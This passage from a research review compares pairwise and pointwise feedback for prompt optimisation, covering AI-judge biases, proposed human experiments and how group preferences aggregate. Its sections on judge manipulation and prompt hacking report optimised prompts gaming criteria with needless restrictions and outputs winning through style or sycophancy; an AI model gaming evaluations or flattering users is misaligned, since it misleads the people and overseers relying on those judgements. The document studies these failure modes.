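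Thirty volunteers then judged which methods came closest to the targets. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%, while the same search guided by an automatic similarity measure had 32%, even though that measure was calculated using the target itself. Fifty human picks can therefore guide a search well. However, MultiBO adjusts the image model's internal features instead of its prompt, so optimising prompts may take a different number of picks. The people making the picks also had a definite target, which a user with a vague idea of a good summary doesn't have.

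### An experiment that would settle it

The easiest next step would be to repeat APOHF's simulation with one output per prompt in each comparison, a simulated user who is wrong 10% to 25% of the time, and a baseline that learns from equally realistic ratings. This would show how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, but measuring the noise in people's ratings and comparisons would require human participants.

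The main experiment should therefore use people who have their own writing tasks and no validation set, and give each person an hour of reading. One optimiser would learn from comparisons and another from ratings on a fine scale. Both would use the same 200 prompts and the same kind of neural network. Limiting the time instead of the number of answers would avoid deciding whether a comparison counts as one judgement or two. Every round would use a new input, so no prompt could win because of one lucky report.

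A user who has spent an hour comparing summaries will know better what to look for when rating them, which makes it difficult to test both methods on the same person. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a study of how to match people with AI models, suggests a way round this. Its participants used two selection systems side by side, labelled only A and B, and gave both feedback on the same requests. A prompt experiment could alternate between comparisons and ratings in the same way, with different outputs for each optimiser.

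The experiment should save each optimiser's recommended prompt after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, to show how quality improves with effort. Participants would then judge the saved prompts' outputs on new inputs, without knowing which prompt produced each output. The test should also include the user's own first attempt at a prompt and one that a current language model wrote after a short conversation about the task, because the number of comparisons hardly matters if neither optimiser beats these.

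To measure each person's self-consistency, about one pair in ten and some of the rated outputs should appear twice, far enough apart that the user has forgotten the first answer. If each participant gives one overall verdict between the two final prompts, and 65% would really favour the same optimiser, about 85 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment of this size looks feasible, since the human studies of MultiBO and CUPID were of a similar order, with 30 outside judges and 41 participants on text respectively.

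## Whether AI judges compare more reliably than they score

The case for asking people to compare outputs instead of scoring them rests mostly on three problems with scores: some raters are stricter than others, raters' standards drift during a session, and the points on the scale have no fixed meaning. The first two hardly affect an AI judge, because one model can score every output and each call normally starts afresh. The vague scale is still a problem, and a judge may also benefit from seeing two outputs at once. Since the case for human comparisons only partly applies to AI judges, separate evidence is needed on whether their comparisons are more reliable than pointwise scoring, where the judge sees one output at a time.

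### Which format ranks better on average

Wu and colleagues tested both formats by choosing prompts from a fixed pool of 50 for answering search questions. They picked one prompt using comparisons and another by having the judge score answers from 1 to 5 and taking the prompt with the highest average.

The prompt picked by comparisons did better than the one picked by scores in seven of eight tests, each of which combined one judge model with one kind of question. If the formats were equally good, comparisons would win at least seven of eight about 4% of the time, though tests that share a kind of question aren't independent. As in the main test on these questions, an AI judge scored the final results from 1 to 5, which if anything should have favoured scoring.

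In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) offer the explanation that AI judges and people have different ideas of what deserves a 4. They first tried to correct the judge's scores by matching how often it gave each score to how often people did. This cut the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 points on stories but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on news summaries. They then had the judge rank the texts by comparing them. The table shows how closely each format's ranking of news summaries matched human ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

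| Quality judged | GPT-4-turbo, scoring | GPT-4-turbo, comparing | Mistral 7B, scoring | Mistral 7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Comparisons helped except on consistency, where people had given 86.7% of the summaries a 5, leaving few differences to rank. Both AI judges are now out of date.

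In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked AI models instead of prompts. A judge compared the models' answers to benchmark questions without seeing the correct answers, and they used a Bradley–Terry model to turn its picks into a ranking. On four of the five benchmarks, this ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the models' true accuracy.

On average, marking each answer right or wrong separately worked about as well as comparing answers. The strongest judge, o3, put 9.5% of model pairs in the wrong order when comparing answers and 7.5% when marking them separately. Comparisons were clearly better when the judge could answer few of the questions itself. On one set of factual questions, a judge that could answer only 4.9% of them misordered 20% of model pairs with comparisons and 38.2% with separate marking. Three of the four weak judges tested showed this pattern.

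A judge that doesn't know the right answer can still notice signs that an answer is good or bad. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the picks in these comparisons still ranked the models fairly well. One sign of a bad answer was repetition, because the less accurate models often kept repeating themselves after giving an answer. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in a pair, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. Penalising repetition improved the ranking only because the less accurate models happened to repeat themselves more.

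Comparisons can also beat ratings in a way that doesn't help an optimiser, which needs only the order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that comparing academic papers beat rating them because it produced better calibrated scores, not because it ordered the papers better. The advantage disappeared after recalibration.

### Ties and single verdicts

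Scores do worst when the judge has to choose between two particular outputs, because they often tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses with both scores and comparisons. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and comparisons in 3.9%. Choosing by scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over picking at random, while choosing by comparisons achieved 61.2%.

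Most of that difference came from the ties. When the two responses' scores differed, they agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time, not far below the 81.1% for comparisons. The advantage also depended on the task. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring when the judge had to find the best of four responses and Landesberg counted the cost of every call.

Ties matter less to an optimiser that averages scores over 25 reports, because two prompts will rarely have exactly the same average. But averaging can't help if the difference between the prompts is too small to change any individual score. For example, if every summary from both prompts gets a 4, both averages are 4.

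Comparisons have the opposite problem, since a judge will pick a winner even with hardly any reason to. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, the answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, and went against their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. It took 11 repeats to recover that majority with 95% probability. An optimiser would probably do better to use those calls on 11 different reports, which would also average out lucky and unlucky summaries.

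Scores aren't necessarily more consistent than comparisons when a judge repeats an evaluation. For AI-generated images, *GenArena* (2026) found that pointwise scoring made repeated evaluations considerably less consistent.

### Position bias and swapping the order

An AI judge may also favour an answer because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. Across 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

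The direction of position bias can vary even for one model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions. But when its pick between two summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) depended on their order, it chose the second 273 times and the first 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 794 and 1. A fixed correction for each model therefore wouldn't be safe.

The order of the answers seems to affect newer language models much less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Swapping did change the verdicts of all eight typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language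 models, which would make them attractive for running an optimiser that needs 750 comparisons.

The standard fix is to vary the order. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first summary in 30% of comparisons, and in the rest picks the better prompt's summary 70% of the time. If the better prompt's summary always comes second, it wins 49% of comparisons. With a random order, as in the Prompt Duel Optimizer, it wins 64%.

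A stricter approach is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same answer twice, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. If the two calls are independent, about half the pairs in this example become ties, but the better prompt wins 78% of the rest. Liu and colleagues instead average the judge's probabilities over both orders, which raised Mistral 7B's correlation with human ratings of coherence on news summaries from 0.26 to 0.33.

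### Length and style

Swapping the order can't remove a preference for length, because a long summary is long in either position. Earlier studies that Lukassen and colleagues review found that AI judges favour longer answers, and more than people do. *Reliability without Validity* measures this preference as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length, but this correlation could also arise because the longer answers were better. Padding an answer without improving it tests the effect of length more directly. Lukassen and colleagues pad the better answer as well as the worse one, since a judge might find padding either thorough or long-winded.

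Remeli and Hardt correct for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B) + w × d)

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w is how strongly the judge favours longer answers. They estimate w together with the latent scores, then rank by u alone. Correcting for length and formatting barely changed their rankings of models. For prompts, the correction works only if length varies enough. If A's summaries are always 100 words longer than B's, comparisons of those two can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. The method also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

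Comparing outputs can let a small preference for one style decide the winner, for the same reason that it removes a rater's offset. Suppose a judge's impression of an output is q + s, where q is its quality and s is the appeal of its style. The judge compares q(A) + s(A) with q(B) + s(B). If the two outputs are equally good, q cancels and any difference in s decides the winner. With pointwise scoring, the same difference may be too small to change the score.

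*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that whether judges did better by comparing or scoring depended on the answers being judged. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers, while LLMBar-Adversarial pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't follow it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed with people.

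| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparing | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparing | LLMBar, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Part of this reversal may come from how the judges scored. On MT-Bench, they gave whole-number scores, which can easily tie. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability, which makes ties rare.

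In 64 of 100 wrong comparisons examined, the judge's explanation correctly identified what was wrong with the answer it chose but didn't give the flaw enough weight. PRePair addresses this by having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing the two. This improved comparisons on LLMBar for every judge, though on MT-Bench it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. It needs an extra call for each answer, but an optimiser can reuse the assessment whenever that answer appears again.

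### How often distractors change the verdict

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily style can change an AI judge's comparisons and scores. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again. The four judges were open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

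The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with scores from 1 to 7. The rates were almost the same for all three kinds of rewriting. Every comparison used both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the gap.

These figures probably overstate the advantage of scoring. Some readers may prefer a more confident or polite answer, so not every flip is a mistake. Scores may also flip less because two answers often get the same score. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. When both answers followed all the rules, scoring produced a tie 85% to 93% of the time. Comparisons did so only 2% to 7% of the time, although the judge was allowed to declare a tie. A tie is correct here, but a format that produces ties this often will look stable whether or not it is accurate.

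Another test on the same prompts answers most of this objection. Tripathi and colleagues changed one answer so that it broke one, two or three of the rules, then made it more assertive. Before the change in tone, judges could identify the answer that followed the rules using either format. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, particularly when the altered answer broke only one or two rules, but scores stayed about as accurate.

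Both studies used old judges, and Jeong and colleagues found that the gap on LLMBar was smallest for the strongest judge. Cheap new judges can still be easy to distract. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

### What happens when a search keeps whatever wins

A judge can rank prompts well on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a judge's latent score for a prompt is its quality plus 0.3 times its assertiveness. If the two vary equally and independently in the starting pool, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.96, so it would do very well in a ranking test. Suppose a rewrite then lowers quality by 1 point and raises assertiveness by 4. The latent score rises by 0.2, and the worse prompt wins 55% of the time. After five such rewrites, quality has fallen by 5 points,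 but the new prompt beats the original 73% of the time. If the weight on assertiveness were 0.1, the first rewrite would win only 35% of the time, and the search would usually reject it.

Average ranking is therefore the right test of a judge when the optimiser picks once from a fixed pool, and Wu and colleagues' result favours comparisons. Resistance to manipulation matters more when the optimiser keeps rewriting the winners. The reliability of single verdicts matters most for a method like SPO, which can discard a good prompt after it loses one round.

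Tripathi and colleagues tried one step of such a search. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models optimised to win comparisons. Their repetition cue shows how the good rankings could become unreliable under such optimisation, since a prompt that tells the model never to repeat itself could win more comparisons without making any answer more accurate.

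Late in a search, the remaining prompts may all get the same score, so scoring alone may not be enough to choose between them. A sensible compromise is to search by comparisons, assessing each output separately first as in PRePair, and occasionally have a different judge score the current winner and the starting prompt on new inputs. If the winner keeps winning comparisons but its scores stay flat or fall, the search may be improving only the style of the outputs.

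## Whether the chosen prompts serve helpfulness and other human values

A search can improve the style of outputs without making them more useful, whether a person or an AI judge picks between them. Lin and colleagues compare APOHF to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to align a model's answers with human values. But researchers have rarely asked people whether the winning prompts serve them better.

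### Helpfulness as a GPT-2 score

The most direct evidence comes from the variant of APOHF that picks responses instead of prompts. Lin and colleagues tested it on ten questions from a helpfulness dataset published by Anthropic. They simulated the user with a reward model built from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained on Anthropic's data to score answers for helpfulness.

One question was what there is to do in Atlantic City. The chosen answer scored 81.96 at the start, 91.46 after 10 rounds and 180.14 after 20. The first two answers were short paragraphs that mentioned the boardwalk, the casinos and the beach. The third was a longer, numbered list of eight kinds of attraction. Lin and colleagues consider the third answer the most useful, and many tourists would probably agree, although the researchers did not ask any.

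The scores are a poor measure of how much better the list is. They have no fixed zero, so going from 82 to 180 doesn't mean that the answer became twice as helpful. They would also make the simulated user oddly decisive. It would pick the second paragraph over the first in all but about one comparison in 13,000, although a real person would struggle to tell them apart.

The search also cycled through the ten questions, so after 20 rounds the simulated user had compared only two pairs of answers about Atlantic City. APOHF probably learned to favour the list mostly from the other nine questions, and general features such as length and layout carry over most easily from one question to another.

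A question about life insurance gave a more convincing result. The first answer was that the choice between term and whole life insurance depends on the customer's circumstances. After ten rounds, APOHF chose an answer explaining that term insurance is usually cheaper, and the score rose from 45.54 to 100.96. The experiment is good evidence that APOHF can find answers that a reward model scores highly, but it is evidence about helpfulness only to the extent that GPT-2's scores reflect helpfulness.

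### A rewriter trained on other people's preferences

In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used existing preferences, some from people and some from AI. They collected about 14,000 requests, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. ChatGPT read each pair of responses and rewrote the request to ask for whatever had made the preferred one better. Cheng and colleagues then trained a small Llama 2 model on the original and rewritten requests to rewrite new requests by itself. Users don't have to compare responses, and the rewriter works with any language model.

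The table shows how often each model's answer to the rewritten request beat its answer to the original, averaged over four sets of requests. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model answering | Who rewrote the request | Rewritten request won | Original request won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The trained rewriter | 54.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without preference data | 46.3% | 41.7% |
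| GPT-4 | The trained rewriter | 42.8% | 32.7% |
| Claude 2 | The trained rewriter | 49.0% | 40.1% |

The preference data clearly helped, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less when it rewrote the requests without that data. On two small open models, rewriting requests did about as well as direct preference optimization, a standard way of training a model's weights on preferences. All these models are out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

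GPT-4 and Claude, not people, judged the comparisons in the table. The rewritten requests often asked for explanations or extra detail, and Cheng and colleagues think the method did especially well on open-ended requests because it made answers more comprehensive. AI judges of that period tended to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect that bias.

The rewriter would also be a poor choice for the user with the summaries. Cheng and colleagues found that it tends to change the passage as well as the instruction when someone asks for a summary, because its training data included few such requests. The user would then get a summary of an altered report.

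### What human raters checked

The papers on two of the methods that use an AI judge include small human studies. Wu and colleagues took 20 search questions for which their AI judge had given different scores to the answers from PDO's and SPO's prompts. Ten graduate student volunteers saw the two answers in random order without knowing which method had produced them. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer that the judge had scored higher.

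This is encouraging, but it tests the judge more than the prompts. Wu and colleagues chose only questions on which the judge found a difference, and they asked the volunteers to apply the judge's criteria of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The 87% doesn't measure how often people preferred PDO's answers, or show whether they would have chosen the same criteria themselves.

Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers at their own company to rate prompts from PrefPO and TextGrad without knowing which method had written each one. Each prompt could get up to two points for being easy to read, two for specifying the task well and two for being easy to maintain. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. The sample covered only ten tasks, and the raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17. The raters saw the prompts and the task criteria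 but not the outputs, so the ratings matter more to an engineer who edits the prompt than to someone who reads its outputs.

### When people prefer the worse output

Even a large human study could mislead if people pick outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose a user compares two summaries of a report they haven't read. One correctly states that sales fell by 3%, and the other confidently states that sales were steady. The user can tell which summary has the better style but not which is true, and more comparisons like this won't help.

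Length is one of the best-documented influences on which response people choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer response. Correcting for this is difficult because people sometimes want a longer answer. In one of these studies, two ways of reducing a reward model's bias towards length also made the model worse at predicting people's choices, and more than doubled its failures on requests where people favoured the longer response.

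*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that users may favour confident or conversational answers over cautious ones that are just as informative. It also suggests that slow responses may seem less reliable. These warnings are reasonable, but the paper presents them as possible biases and does not measure them.

The evidence on agreement with the user's views is stronger. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured the effects of an AI taking people's side in a conflict. People rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.38 points higher and their own likelihood of using the AI again 0.51 points higher. They also became more convinced that they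 were in the right, by 1.08 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. An optimiser that learned from their approval would move towards responses that made the conflict harder to resolve. Switching from comparisons to numeric ratings wouldn't prevent this, because the people in this study gave ratings.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, people chose the sycophantic response only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The two studies' results may differ because people in the conflict study were judging their own behaviour, and flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else. If so, a user is a better judge of summaries than of feedback on their own writing.

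A bias can also spread because it comes with something people like. In a survey for *Alignment Tampering* (2026), people picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 1,000 requests. The best response was biased and the worst unbiased in 36.05% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. The biased responses may have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that people liked the bias itself. But an optimiser that uses only these picks can't separate the bias from the quality, and would keep both. Using an AI judge might not help, because GPT-4.1 also ranked people's best response above their worst in about 75% of cases.

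### Prompt hacking

A prompt can also win by satisfying the criteria too narrowly. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, which they define as adding restrictions that the criteria don't require, to make outputs more likely to pass. In one of their examples, an advertisement for a dog cage had to be under 200 words and use "unfortunately" three to five times. The hacked prompt set a limit of 150 words, required exactly three uses and banned the word from the start of a sentence. These extra rules leave the model less freedom to write a good advertisement.

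Singhal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for hacking in prompts for IFEval-Hard, a set of requests with strict rules. It flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, including a request for business ideas that asked for a reply in English, which is not really a hack. The researchers therefore put more weight on the difference between the methods than on the exact rates. No person checked the verdicts, and some of the restrictions may be sensible, since someone with a strict limit of 300 words might well ask for 280.

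Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparisons lead to more cautious edits than scores do. They also point out that PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt, so restrictions have fewer chances to accumulate. They didn't test either explanation, and the two methods differ in other ways. Telling the rewriter to make minimal changes reduced the rate to 31%, but it also lowered the share of requests PrefPO solved from 82.4% to 75.7%.

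The GPT-4.1 check covered only restrictions on structure and formatting. Human comparisons could also reward restrictions on content. Suppose the user dislikes jargon, and a prompt that bans technical terms wins every comparison on sales reports. With the same prompt, the model might summarise a report on a chemical spill without naming the chemical. The user can read the winning prompt and delete the ban, which is much easier than finding a similar fault in a model's weights.

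### A mild majority against a strong minority

Choosing one prompt for a whole department also requires combining different people's preferences. Suppose ten employees need summaries of the same reports. Prompt A leaves out minor safety incidents and prompt B lists them all. Eight employees slightly prefer A because it is shorter, but the other two are safety officers who can hardly do their jobs with it. The table shows how useful each prompt is to each group on a scale from 0 to 10.

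| | Eight other employees | Two safety officers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 7 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Prompt B | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |

B is more useful on average. But if these numbers are the employees' latent scores, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model predicts that each of the eight will pick A 73% of the time, and that the officers will almost always pick B. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, A wins 58% of them, and collecting more would only make the optimiser more likely to choose A, the less useful option.

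The picks contain some information about how strongly people feel. If the eight preferred A by only half a point, they would pick it 62% of the time, and B would win slightly more than half of all the comparisons. But the picks reveal strength only when preferences are weak, because people with strong preferences nearly always pick the option they prefer, however strong the preference is.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

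Ratings could work better here. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numeric scores recovers the average when people differ. In the department, B would correctly get the higher average rating. However, this works only if a point means the same to everyone, and the officers could exaggerate their scores to get their way.

### What comparisons reveal about a group

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the Bradley–Terry–Luce model fits one set of scores to people who disagree, the scores rank the options by their average win rate against the others, provided every pair is compared equally often. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

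Suppose five employees choose between prompts for short, medium and long summaries. Three rank them short, medium, long, and the other two rank them medium, long, short. The short prompt beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. The medium prompt wins 40% of the votes against the short one and all of them against the long one, so its average is 70%. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model would therefore rank the medium prompt first, while PDO would choose the short one, because it looks for a prompt that beats all the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over such a winner, and lists this as a known failure.

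Nobody ranks the medium prompt last, so it looks like a reasonable compromise, but it wins only because the pool includes the long prompt, which nobody ranks first. Without the long prompt, the short one would win by three votes to two. The three employees who want short summaries could also get their way by pretending to prefer long summaries to medium ones, which would cut the medium prompt's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. APOHF's result would be harder to predict because APOHF doesn't show every pair equally often.

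Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average usefulness a group can lose. They give each person a usefulness score u between 0 and 1 for every option, and assume that the person prefers x to y with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

A higher β means more consistent picks. They define distortion as the highest average usefulness that any option offers, divided by the average usefulness of what a method chooses, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

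(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. With β at 5, a person with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For some groups, the chosen option would then be only about 40% as useful on average as the best one.

When β is large, the Borda count can do about twice as badly as this bound. A method called maximal lotteries comes close to the bound. It chooses between options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option would beat its choice on average. For the three pizza toppings that beat each other in a circle, it would choose each a third of the time. These are worst-case results, and a department whose members have similar tastes might lose very little.

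Echenique and colleagues prove that response times make it possible to recover the average preference even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of scores for each option, where a wide range indicates that people disagree about that option. An optimiser could use these ranges to avoid prompts that some people find useless.

A company that knows who gave each answer could also fit separate scores for each employee and average them. This would take many more comparisons. It would also give more weight to people who answer consistently, because consistent picks count as strong preferences in the model.

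### One user's own prompt

APOHF's supporters can reply that it tunes a prompt for one person, so there is no minority to outvote. Theory supports them up to a point, since Gölz and colleagues note that if someone with fixed preferences compared every pair enough times, their comparisons would be enough to work out the gaps between their scores, and therefore the best option.

But one user can have the same problem across different reports. Suppose eight of ten reports are about sales and two are about safety, and the numbers in the earlier table are the user's own scores for prompts A and B on each kind. A would again win 58% of the comparisons, although B would be more useful on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a person's choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", and their examples include the day of the week and a mixture of goals. In this case,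 the user knows which reports are about safety and can tune a separate prompt for them.

The reply also holds only when the user is the main person affected. A manager who tunes a prompt for a customer service chatbot is choosing for the customers, and may prefer answers that sound polite but don't solve their problems. Someone who tunes a prompt for advice about arguments with a partner may keep picking answers that take their own side, and the partner has no say in the comparisons.
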